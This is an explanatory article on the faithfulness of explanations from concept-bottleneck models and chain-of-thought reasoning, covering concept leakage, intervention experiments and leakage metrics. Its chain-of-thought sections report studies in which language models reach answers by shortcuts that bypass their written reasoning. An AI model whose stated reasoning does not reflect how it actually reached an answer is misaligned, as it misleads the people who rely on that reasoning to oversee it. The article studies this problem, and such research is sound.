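# Faithfulness of explanations from concept-bottleneck models and from chain-of-thought reasoning

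## What it takes for an explanation to match the computation

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output through a very large number of intermediate values, most of which correspond to nothing a person could name. Two kinds of model also produce something readable along the way. A concept-bottleneck model scores each of a list of named concepts, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", and then computes its output from those scores. A language model that uses chain-of-thought reasoning writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. People often take the scores or the text as the reason for the output. Whether they are right depends on the explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely the scores or text match the computation that produced the output.

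### Named scores and a weighted sum

Models that predict attributes first and a label second go back at least to face and animal recognition in 2009. The current form comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who split a network in two. The concept encoder g takes the input x and returns a list of concept scores c. The final predictor f takes those scores, and nothing else, and returns the output y:

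c = g(x), y = f(c)

Both parts learn from examples that people have labeled with both the concepts and the correct output. After training, the model needs only the input. Their two applications were grading knee x-rays from ten clinical variables and sorting bird photographs into 200 species from 112 attributes. For the birds, f was a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum for each species. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on such models in *What's in the Bottle?* and found that linear layers were by far the most popular final predictor.

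A small invented model shows the attraction. It has three concepts and knows two species, and the encoder has just scored a photograph.

| Concept | Score | Weight, blackbird | Contribution, blackbird | Weight, crow | Contribution, crow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black body | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Red shoulder patch | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.40 | −2.0 | −1.60 |
| Curved beak | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
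| Total | | | 4.05 | | 0.70 |

Each contribution is the score times the weight. The model outputs "red-winged blackbird" because 4.05 is larger than 0.70, and 2.40 is the exact amount the patch score added to the blackbird total. The table can also be used to calculate the output for a different score. If someone sets the patch score to 0 by hand (a concept intervention), the blackbird total falls to 1.65 and the crow total rises to 2.30, so the output becomes "crow".

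Koh and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this: they study changes to a predicted concept inside the model, not changes to the concept in reality. The sum shows what f does with a patch score of 0, but not whether g would have given a score near 0 to a bird with no red patch.

### A chain of thought and the answer after it

For a language model, write z for the chain of thought and a for the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, gives the process as two draws from the model's own probabilities, which in this notation are:

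z ~ p(z | x), a ~ p(a | x, z)

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model samples the text z given the input x, and then samples the answer given both x and z. Suppose x is a written description of a bird, and z reads "the body is black and there is a red patch on the shoulder, so this is a red-winged blackbird". When the model produces its answer, it has access to that sentence, the whole description, and the internal activations it computed while reading the description, so it may not use the sentence at all. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes to the answer, one from the prompt through the chain of thought and a shortcut directly from the prompt. A concept-bottleneck model without a side channel does not have this shortcut.

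Language models often do better when they write out their reasoning before answering, so the writing probably helps in some way. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) lists three possible sources of the gain: the visible text, the extra computation that comes with producing it, and the hidden states that the text helps to organise. Ordinary prompting comparisons change several of these at once, so we can't tell from a higher score which one caused it.

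In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) took a run with a chain of thought and replaced the hidden states at the chain's positions, one layer at a time, with states from a run without one. They measured how much this lowered the log-probability of a reference answer and compared the drop with the effect of the same operation at randomly chosen other positions. This comparison gives each layer an index between 0 and 1. Across eleven open models, the index averaged over layers ranged from zero for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct.

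These low values are weaker evidence than they look. As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn, a model can read the text in an early layer and carry its content to other positions. Overwriting the chain's positions after that has no effect. Averaging over layers also dilutes an effect confined to a narrow band of them. An index of zero means only that overwriting the chain's positions had no more effect than overwriting random ones, or that both effects were too small to count. The experiment does support the conclusion that reliance on the text varies considerably between models and can't be judged from how fluent the text is.

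### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, a distinction on which most later work relies. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. If developers train a separate text generator on human-written explanations and attach it to a classifier, its output will probably be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible explanation beside it, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

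Jacovi and Goldberg argue against measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human ratings of explanation quality, because a person who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

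They also argue that a designer's description of a model as "inherently interpretable" should be verified with the same tests that apply to explanations produced after the fact. This matters for concept-bottleneck models, which are obvious candidates for an exemption.

Their last argument is that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so it will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. If the only verdicts are "faithful" and "unfaithful", these counterexamples make every method unfaithful and the verdict useless. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, perhaps a single one, but they leave open how to measure this. The argument seems right in general, though it hardly applies to the linear layer of the bird model, where the table of contributions is the computation.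 The simplification happens earlier, where one short phrase stands for the output of a deep network.

No one can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, as Sun notes. Sun's thesis reports that training a model to do better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness did not consistently improve the others. That is some reason to think "faithfulness" covers several properties that are better distinguished.

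### Name accuracy, dependence and completeness

An explanation that matches the computation has three distinct properties. Name accuracy means that each item named in the explanation represents what its name or wording describes. Dependence means that the output changes when those items change. Completeness means that the explanation includes everything that affected the output.

The bird model can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose the encoder computes "red shoulder patch" from the shape of the head, because birds with that head nearly always had the patch in the training photographs. Setting the score to 0 still changes the answer to "crow", so dependence holds. No other path reaches the output, so the table is complete. But the name is wrong, so someone who reads that the red patch contributed 2.40 is misled.

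Now suppose that every name is accurate but the weights on "curved beak" are zero for both species. Even if the encoder detects beaks perfectly, an explanation that cites the beak cites something that made no difference to the answer. A concept can also affect the totals without changing the answer. With the original weights, raising the beak score from 0.1 to 1 lowers the blackbird total to 2.70 and raises the crow total to 1.15, so the answer is still blackbird. A test that counts only changed answers would miss this effect.

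Now add a side channel, a path from the photograph to the output that bypasses the concepts, and let it add 0.5 to the blackbird total whenever there are reeds in the background. The total is 4.55, of which the table accounts for 4.05, so the explanation is incomplete. Dependence survives: with the patch score at 0, the blackbird has 2.15 and the crow still wins with 2.30. If the reeds add 3.0 instead, the blackbird keeps a total of 4.65 after the same edit and wins anyway. A large enough side channel therefore damages dependence along with completeness. (Information can also travel inside the scores, beyond what their names convey, which is leakage.)

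The same questions apply to a chain of thought. Edit tests measure dependence by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. Hint tests measure completeness by adding a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the text mentions it. Name accuracy is harder to test because it requires some independent idea of what inside the model corresponds to a sentence such as "there is a red patch on the shoulder".

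Jia and colleagues give a more formal set of conditions:

- Sufficiency: H(a | z) is low, so the text leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: I(x; a | z) ≈ 0, so once the text is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the text, so changing the text changes the answer.

They point out that these conditions are logically independent. A text can contain enough to determine the answer even if the model never used it, and a model can use a text that omits something important from the prompt. Necessity is close to dependence, and their completeness is close to completeness as defined above. None of their conditions covers name accuracy, so a model that wrote "red patch" whenever it had detected the reeds could satisfy all of them. Terms also vary across the field. Knab and colleagues use "completeness" to mean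 that a set of concepts holds enough information to predict the correct label, which concerns the task rather than the explanation of a given output.

### The step from input to scores

The structure of a concept-bottleneck model guarantees that the model computes its output from its concept scores. Whether those scores match the concepts they are named after depends entirely on training. Koh and colleagues estimate this match by concept accuracy, the share of concepts that the model predicts correctly on images held back from training. They add in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations could still do well if the held-back images are skewed.

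The bird dataset has a problem of this sort. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model that recognises the species can then get every concept right without looking at the wing or the beak. They compared the species-level labels with the original annotations of individual photographs and found agreement on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model that reported just what each photograph shows would therefore score near 82%, whereas the bird models of 2020 scored about 97%. The 82% is rough, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph and some of those annotations are mistaken. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain unless the models use cues to the species.

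A more direct test uses a counterfactual input, which is a copy of the original input with only one feature changed, such as the same photograph of a bird with its red patch painted black. If the patch score drops and the other scores stay the same, the patch score's name is probably accurate. If the model's output changes, the feature mattered to the output. Copies that differ in only one feature are difficult to make, so researchers often blur one part of the image instead.

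Saralajew and colleagues tested a concept embedding model, a variant whose final predictor receives an internal vector for each concept. They blurred the body part that each concept refers to and, as a control, random parts of the image. On a scale from 0 to 1, blurring the right part lowered the concept score by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than a random blur did. The predicted species still changed in 19.4% of cases. Removing the evidence therefore affected the output while barely changing the concept scores, which counts against both name accuracy and completeness.

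They also tested a model built so that each score comes from one small patch of the image, 33 by 33 pixels. Blurring the right part lowered the score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than a random blur did. The drops in the two models are not directly comparable because the scales and image preparation differ. Even in this model, many scores came from the wrong place. With species-level labels, the strongest response fell near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is a good guide to the species, and the model used it to score concepts about the rest of the bird. When the researchers trained on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% and 46%. Limiting each score to a small patch is evidently not enough to make it come from the right part if the labels reward a shortcut.

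In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps, which mark the pixels a score is most sensitive to. They found that the "wing pattern" score responded to the entire bird and that the "leg color" score did not respond to the leg, but they doubted whether saliency methods were suited to this test. Blurring, which does not depend on saliency maps, gives a similar result and so strengthens the finding. Knab and colleagues report that comparatively few papers check whether scores respond to the intended concept, and that there is no standard protocol for doing so.

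Counterfactual inputs work for text as well. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six language models 150 medical exam questions and had them cite the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted one cited concept from the question and asked again. In their example of a newborn with several malformations, deleting the heart defect changed GPT-4o-mini's answer, but deleting the facial features did not. Across all models, 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

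That figure needs some caution. Two concepts that the worked example counts as causes, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are diagnoses the model had supplied, not findings in the case summary, so it is unclear what the deletion removed. The models also gave varying answers when asked the same question ten times, so some of the changes after deletions may be due to chance. Conversely, a deleted symptom may have mattered even when the answer stayed the same, because the remaining symptoms were enough to support it.

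In all these cases the names existed before anyone ran the test. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the internal activations of an already trained model as a combination of a few active features out of a very large number. Only then do people, or other models, look at what activates each feature and name it. Knab and colleagues contrast this discovery of features after training with a concept bottleneck, which imposes a short list of concepts during training. The name is a guess about what the feature responds to, so it needs the same checks as the label on a concept score.

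## The first concept bottlenecks and the information that leaks through them

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks on two sets of images with different kinds of concept label. The knee data contained 36,369 examples from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collects x-rays and clinical records of patients at risk of arthritis. The model had to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and calcification. Radiologists use the same features to assign the grade. They had labeled these features separately for each knee, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels. The bird data contained 11,788 photographs with the species-level labels described earlier.

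For each task, Koh and colleagues started from an existing image network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and trained the network further as the concept encoder g. For the knee task, the final predictor f was a small three-layer network instead of a linear layer.

### Three ways of training

They compared three ways of fitting the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from the images, and f learns to predict the output from the true labels. Only after training does f receive scores from g.
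- In sequential training, g learns in the same way, and f then learns from the scores that g produces, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising a single sum: L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_concept(g_j(x), c_j).

λ sets how heavily concept errors are weighted relative to output errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained without the concepts, and as λ grows, training approaches the sequential method. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the most accurate output while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knee task and 0.01 for the bird task.

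| Model | Knees: error in grade (root mean square) | Birds: species wrong | Birds: concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the bird photos, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points. The joint model recovered most of that loss, which Koh and colleagues attribute to joint training letting the model modify its concepts to improve its predictions. They presented this as an advantage, but it also means that a joint model's "red wing" score may include information about things other than red wings.

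The joint bottleneck model also coped better than the ordinary network when backgrounds changed between training and testing. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's error rate in identifying species was 62.7%, and the joint model's was 48.2%. Because several species share each concept, the concept appeared against several backgrounds in training, so the background was a poor cue to it. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to have the same effect.

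### What corrections did

The main attraction of the design was that an expert could correct a concept score and get a better prediction. In the tests, a program rather than an expert made the corrections, replacing the model's scores with the recorded concept values. On the knee data, correcting two concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, since its final predictor had been trained on true concept labels.

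To correct a concept in the sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues had to convert a yes-or-no label into a raw score. In these models, f receives the encoder's raw score, an unbounded number that the sigmoid function would turn into a probability. A "yes" has no obvious equivalent on that scale, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite score. They therefore set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" and the 5th for "no". They corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the photograph showed the relevant part. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups of concepts had been corrected. They describe these results as optimistic, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and they assume that all birds of a species look alike.

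Koh and colleagues trained one joint model on the knee data with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, so that it gave the grade far more weight than the concepts. When they replaced its concept scores with the true values, its error went up slightly. They attribute this to concept scores that were not well aligned with the true concepts. But correcting misaligned scores should help most, unless the final predictor was getting useful information from the misalignment.

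### How 0.91 and 0.97 can mean different things

Take two equally common species, A and B, that both have red wings. The label for "red wing" is "yes" for every photograph, so it can't help anyone to tell them apart. Now suppose that the encoder gives a score of 0.91 to birds of species A and 0.97 to birds of species B. Both scores are right by the usual standard, since both round to "yes". Suppose also that the final predictor computes

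D = 100 × (score − 0.94)

and chooses B when D is positive. A score of 0.91 gives D = −3, which the sigmoid turns into a 95% probability of A. A score of 0.97 gives D = +3 and a 95% probability of B. The digits after the decimal point have told the predictor which species it is looking at. Had it received only the label, it would have seen "yes" both times and could have done no better than toss a coin.

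This information is leakage, and joint training encourages it. With the usual logarithmic loss, scoring a red wing at 0.91 instead of 0.97 adds 0.064 to the concept loss, or 0.0006 after weighting by the λ that Koh and colleagues used for the birds. Telling the species apart with 95% confidence instead of guessing lowers the task loss from 0.69 to 0.05, a reduction about a thousand times as large as the weighted increase in concept loss.

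The weight doesn't need to be as large as 100 if the model passes on raw scores instead of probabilities. A probability of 0.91 becomes a raw score of 2.31 and 0.97 becomes 3.48, the same gap as between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.76, so a weight of about 5 separates the species equally well. Koh and colleagues trained one joint bird model that passed on probabilities. It made more errors than the raw-score version before any concepts were corrected (22.4% against 19.9%), but it responded better to corrections. They suspected that the sigmoid made training harder. Another possibility is that it left less room for leakage.

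The example also shows how an accurate correction can make a right answer wrong. An expert looks at a bird of species A, confirms that its wing is red, and sets the score to 1. D becomes +6, and the model changes its answer from A to B because the correction overwrote the 0.91 that the model had been using to identify the species.

The model's prediction still depends on the score, but the score now has two faults as an explanation. First, its name is only partly accurate, because the score responds to red wings (a bird without them would score near zero) but also to something else. Second, the list of concepts is incomplete, because it omits whatever the encoder used to distinguish A from B, perhaps the tail or the background.

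### The first evidence and the first remedies

The problem came to light within about a year, when saliency maps by Margeloiu and colleagues raised doubts about what the encoder responds to. In the same year, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) examined how the final predictor uses the concept scores. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that continuous scores, whether probabilities or raw values, can let the predictor exploit information about other concepts or about the output itself. The problem therefore lay in the format of the scores as well as in the encoder. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues also described a hybrid model, which adds unnamed units alongside the concept scores and lets the final predictor use both.

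In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) proposed the most direct remedy, rounding the concept scores. Their hard models pass only a yes or a no to the final predictor, so 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1. Rounding also discards legitimate information, such as how strongly one concept suggests another. Their autoregressive version restores some of this information by predicting the concepts in sequence, each based partly on the earlier ones. They also tried adding a side channel for information the concepts fail to capture. This reduces the pressure on the scores to carry that information, but the concepts then no longer fully account for the prediction.

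Rounding also shows how much a model had been relying on leakage. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) compared models with and without rounding on Shapes3D, a set of artificial scenes in which every property is known. The models predicted an object's shape from concepts that gave little indication of it. The colours of the floor and wall, which would have helped, were left out. All the models predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy. A standard concept-bottleneck model also got 100% of the shapes right, while the autoregressive model, whose final predictor received only rounded values, got 29.7%. The standard model's explanations therefore showed correct concepts beside every correct answer, although those concepts could support only about 30% accuracy.

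### Two scores for leakage

Measuring leakage requires separating the information a concept score should contain from the information it should not. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) do this by using the true concept label as a baseline. They define two leakage scores, written below for a single concept i or a pair of concepts i and j. In the formulas, c is the true label, ĉ is the model's concept score, y is the correct output, H is uncertainty, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

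Concepts-task leakage: CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Interconcept leakage: ICL_ij = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j)] / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)))

The first measure, CTL, detects when a score is more informative about the output than its concept is. In the example with two species, y has one bit of uncertainty. The label "red wing" removes none of it and the score removes all of it, so CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. If red wings did distinguish the species, the label would also remove the whole bit, and CTL would be 0, because CTL counts only the information about y that the score carries beyond the label.

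Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures how much more information two concept scores share than their true labels do. Suppose red wings and curved beaks occur independently, but the encoder scores red wings slightly higher on birds with curved beaks. The scores then share information that the labels don't, so ICL is above zero. Correcting the wing score would also change the information it carries about the beak. Black wings and black tails often occur together, so the formula subtracts this natural overlap to avoid counting it as leakage.

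Leakage scores use the concept label as their baseline, so they can miss a concept score that comes from the wrong part of the image. If the encoder that scored "red shoulder patch" from the shape of the head got the label right every time, it would add no information beyond the label, and its measured leakage would be zero. The subtraction can also hide leakage when a concept score loses half a bit of genuine information about y and gains half a bit from elsewhere, because the difference is zero. Low leakage is one part of name accuracy, but it doesn't replace checking where in the image a concept score comes from.

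Parisini and colleagues report that their two scores strongly predict how models behave under concept interventions, and do so better than existing alternatives. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, also use information theory to estimate how much unintended information the concept representations encode. Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a metric, Irrelevant Concept Contribution, which they describe as the first to quantify leakage directly, although at least two other leakage measures appeared the same year.

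The framework also helps to identify the causes of leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) lists three from the work of Parisini and colleagues. The first is too little weight on the concepts in training, which fits the knee model that got worse when corrected. The second is an incomplete list of concepts, of which Shapes3D is an extreme case. The third is a final predictor of the wrong form. If the output depends on a concept in a way that a weighted sum can't express, training can compensate by changing the concept score into a form that the weighted sum can use.

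In a case study, Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models, whose vectors leak some task information by design, also leak information between concepts.

### Detecting concepts and preventing leakage

In models that read text and images together, Moreau and colleagues looked for a trade-off between detecting concepts well and keeping other information out of them, and at first found the opposite. Their main dataset pairs news abstracts with photographs in four categories: sports, music, food and technology. A jointly trained model with 195 concepts classified 98.1% of the articles correctly, close to the 98.5% of a network without concepts. In this model, concepts with moderate or high detection accuracy had significantly lower task leakage than poorly detected ones, and concepts that leaked information about the output also tended to leak information about each other.

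This is plausible because a score that follows its label closely can carry less other information. In one of their examples, the score for "athletic performance" was high for sports articles early in training, but it also took distinctly different values for food, music and technology articles. Athletic performance has no more to do with food than with technology, so these differences could only have given the predictor information about an article's category. Later in training, the score's distributions for those three categories had nearly merged.

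Moreau and colleagues reached this point with two changes. They added a penalty on task leakage to the training loss, using a smooth estimate of the CTL formula. They also replaced the weighted sum in the final predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network layer, which adds up learned curves, one for each concept and category. A concept's contribution can then level off at high scores, for instance, and one can still read off what each concept contributed. In separate tests of the two changes, the curves cut the concept detection error by half, from 0.220 to 0.107, and task leakage by 30%. The penalty cut task leakage by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. It also reduced interconcept leakage, which it did not target.

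A trade-off does appear when they compare whole models. The table shows their results for the news articles with the smaller of their two base networks. Label-free and CT-CBM are earlier designs that they adapted to text and images.

| Model | Accuracy | Concept detection error | Task leakage (CTL) | Interconcept leakage (ICL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 97.3% | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
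| Label-free | 98.1% | 1.806 | 0.388 | 0.130 |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.296 | 0.377 | 0.136 |
| Moreau and colleagues' model | 97.7% | 0.079 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The independent model detected concepts best, and the new model had the lowest task leakage. When Moreau and colleagues added their two changes to independent training, leakage fell on both datasets they tried, but concept detection improved on one and worsened on the other. They acknowledge a tension between reducing leakage and detecting concepts. The loss of accuracy was more consistent, at 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points. It was much larger on a reduced bird task with 15 species, where the ordinary network reached 91.3%, their own model 79.3% and the independent model 66.2%. With the larger base network, the independent model had less task leakage on the birds than theirs did (0.025 against 0.045), contrary to their claim that their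 model had the lowest leakage throughout.

They also corrected concepts one after another on the news articles. Only their own model kept improving. The independent model improved at first and then slipped slightly, and CT-CBM got worse, as expected from its high leakage. Label-free leaked as much as CT-CBM but hardly changed, which they attributed to its poor concept detection. So even among these four models, leakage alone did not determine how a model responded to corrections.

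All of these figures depend on what counts as a true concept value. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model, proposed the concepts for the news articles, and two other networks, not people, scored each article by its similarity to the concept's name. "Correcting" a score here means replacing one network's number with another's. A low detection error shows good agreement with those networks, which may not have recognised athletic performance.

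### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the standard training objective permits leakage, and that better concepts or more careful tuning will not remove it. The model predicts each concept c_j from an internal value z_j. Training makes I(z_j; c_j) as large as possible, so that z_j contains everything about the concept. But the objective does not limit I(z_j; x | c_j), the information about the image x that z_j still contains once the value of the concept is known. In the worst case, z_j could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective perfectly. On this view, the standard design limits the number of channels but not the information that passes through them, which a bottleneck is supposed to restrict.

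Their alternative, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty on the missing quantity. For a yes-or-no concept, they set a target for z_j of +3 for yes and −3 for no, and penalise its distance from that target. Training therefore pushes z_j toward the same value for every red-winged bird, whatever its species. A weight γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The fixed targets also make corrections simpler, because changing a concept to "yes" in Almudévar and colleagues' model always means inserting +3. The standard model has no single score for "yes". Both 0.91 and 0.97 have been used for it, and the 95th-percentile rule picks a value by convention. Almudévar and colleagues point out that this rule has no basis in probability theory, because the right value depends on how the scores are distributed for birds that have the concept.

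To test for leakage, they withheld some known properties from the concept list and trained a separate classifier to recover them from the z values. The leakage figures below are the percentage of the uncertainty about the withheld properties that the z values removed, beyond what the true concept labels could remove. MPI3D is another set of images with known properties, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of everyday objects and animals, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals. The minimal model is the one with the highest γ.

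| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, minimal | Leakage, standard | Leakage, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.9% | 24.9% | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 30.1% | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 70.5% | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Birds | 77.6% | 73.5% | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AwA2 | 91.1% | 88.7% | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The first two rows are strong evidence for the diagnosis. The standard models also retained properties irrelevant to the task, such as the orientation of the scene, which the minimal models discarded completely. The remedy is much weaker on photographs. For CIFAR-10, the strictest setting removed hardly any of the measured leakage and still lowered accuracy by more than three points. For the birds, the reduction in leakage is about as large as the variation between training runs. Almudévar and colleagues concede that removing leakage completely remains difficult on varied data.

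They say that the loss of accuracy should not count against their model, since it shows that predictions rely less on information outside the concepts. This follows if the aim is name accuracy, as it is here, where the value labelled "red wing" should represent red wings and nothing else. Improving name accuracy also makes the explanation more complete, because the values carry less information that their names don't describe. Whether anyone would want to use a model that names 30% of the shapes correctly is a separate question.

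### The case for letting information through

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from that separate matter. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and no one can foresee every concept that a task will need. If "scales" is missing from a list of animal features, a model restricted to the list will struggle to recognise reptiles. On this argument a concept model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use, so the aim should be leakage that does no harm. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this benign leakage and gives two conditions for it. They assume that the model's internal representation of each concept divides into a part that a correction changes and a residual that it leaves alone:

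- Sufficiency: the residuals contain all the information about the output that the image has and the concepts lack, or I(y; R | C) ≈ I(y; x | C), where R stands for the residuals and C for the true concepts.
- Localisation: what a concept contributes to the prediction is found in the part that a correction changes, and has not spread into the residuals.

The red-wing score fails this test as soon as an expert changes it, because the same number carries information about both the species and the wing. A hybrid model separates the two, using unnamed units for the species and concept scores for the wing. The final predictor may still learn to use the unnamed units and ignore the concepts, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, L_int, which is the task loss after every concept score has been replaced with its true value. To keep this loss low, the predictor has to use the values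 that an expert would supply, and the unnamed units have to contribute information that those values lack.

The main test used the bird dataset with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model, which leaks very little, identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model that added 500 unnamed units and was trained with L_int reached 73.3%. It predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model and gained more from corrections. Without L_int, a large hybrid model gained almost nothing from corrections. L_int had a surprisingly strong effect even on an ordinary network trained without a concept-prediction loss. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote selected units in it with true concept values. Afterwards, the network responded to corrections, and those units predicted the concepts well above chance.

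Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the final predictor's five largest weights for each species in the hybrid and independent models. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, compared with 4.45 for two independent models that differed only in their random starting point. Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid uses concepts much as the independent model does, and asks why anyone should consider it less interpretable.

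An explanation that leaves out five hundred small weights can still be incomplete, because together they can contribute a lot, and here they evidently did. The hybrid correctly identified at least a quarter of the test photographs that the independent model got wrong, though both use the same 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when the concept list is incomplete. But a list can be incomplete for the task and still fully explain the output, because the independent model bases its answer only on the 22 scores, even when it names the wrong bird.

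The evidence supports the claim that a model can leak a great deal and still respond properly when someone changes a named concept. Leakage does make the concept names less accurate, as Almudévar and colleagues argue, but it need not make corrections useless, as Espinosa Zarlenga argues. The two papers disagree mostly about which of these properties "interpretable" should cover. Espinosa Zarlenga comes close to saying so, describing a leaky model's partial explanations as still useful and opponents' claims as ill-defined.

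### When only some of the concepts are corrected

The claim about dependence has since needed a qualification, from a group that includes Espinosa Zarlenga. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, accept that useful models will leak. They observe, however, that L_int tests a model with every concept corrected, and that no one will check hundreds of concepts by hand. Someone supervising a model will correct a few and leave the rest. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as the change in average loss,

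η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the loss after the corrections and R_∅ the loss before any. A positive value means that true information made the predictions worse.

They prove that sufficiency and localisation do not rule this out. For any error rate p below one half and any number n, there is a case in which the encoder gets a concept wrong with probability p, and correcting the concept raises the expected squared error by at least n × p. In this case localisation holds exactly and sufficiency fails only by the binary entropy of p. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, sufficiency fails by 0.08 bits and the expected squared error rises by at least 10. Making p smaller and n large enough brings sufficiency arbitrarily close to holding while the harm grows without limit.

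An invented example shows how correcting a concept score can make a prediction worse. The final predictor adds 3 times the "red patch" score to a value from the unnamed units, and the right total for this species is 3. In one photograph the patch is in shadow, so the encoder scores it at 0.2. The unnamed units have learned to compensate for shadows and supply 2.4, so the total is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. When an expert corrects the patch score to 1, the unnamed units still supply 2.4, and the total rises to 5.4. The total is now wrong because the encoder and the unnamed units had learned to compensate for each other's errors, and the expert changed only the encoder's score.

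The proof shows that such cases exist but not how common they are, so Verghese and colleagues also ran experiments. For the bird data, they drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 in models without special training and lowered it by 0.0019 in models trained with L_int. Even with L_int, 91.2% of the orders included at least one point at which the model did worse than before the first correction. The harm was greater for lists that left more of the task unexplained, which is consistent with the argument that incomplete lists cause the problem.

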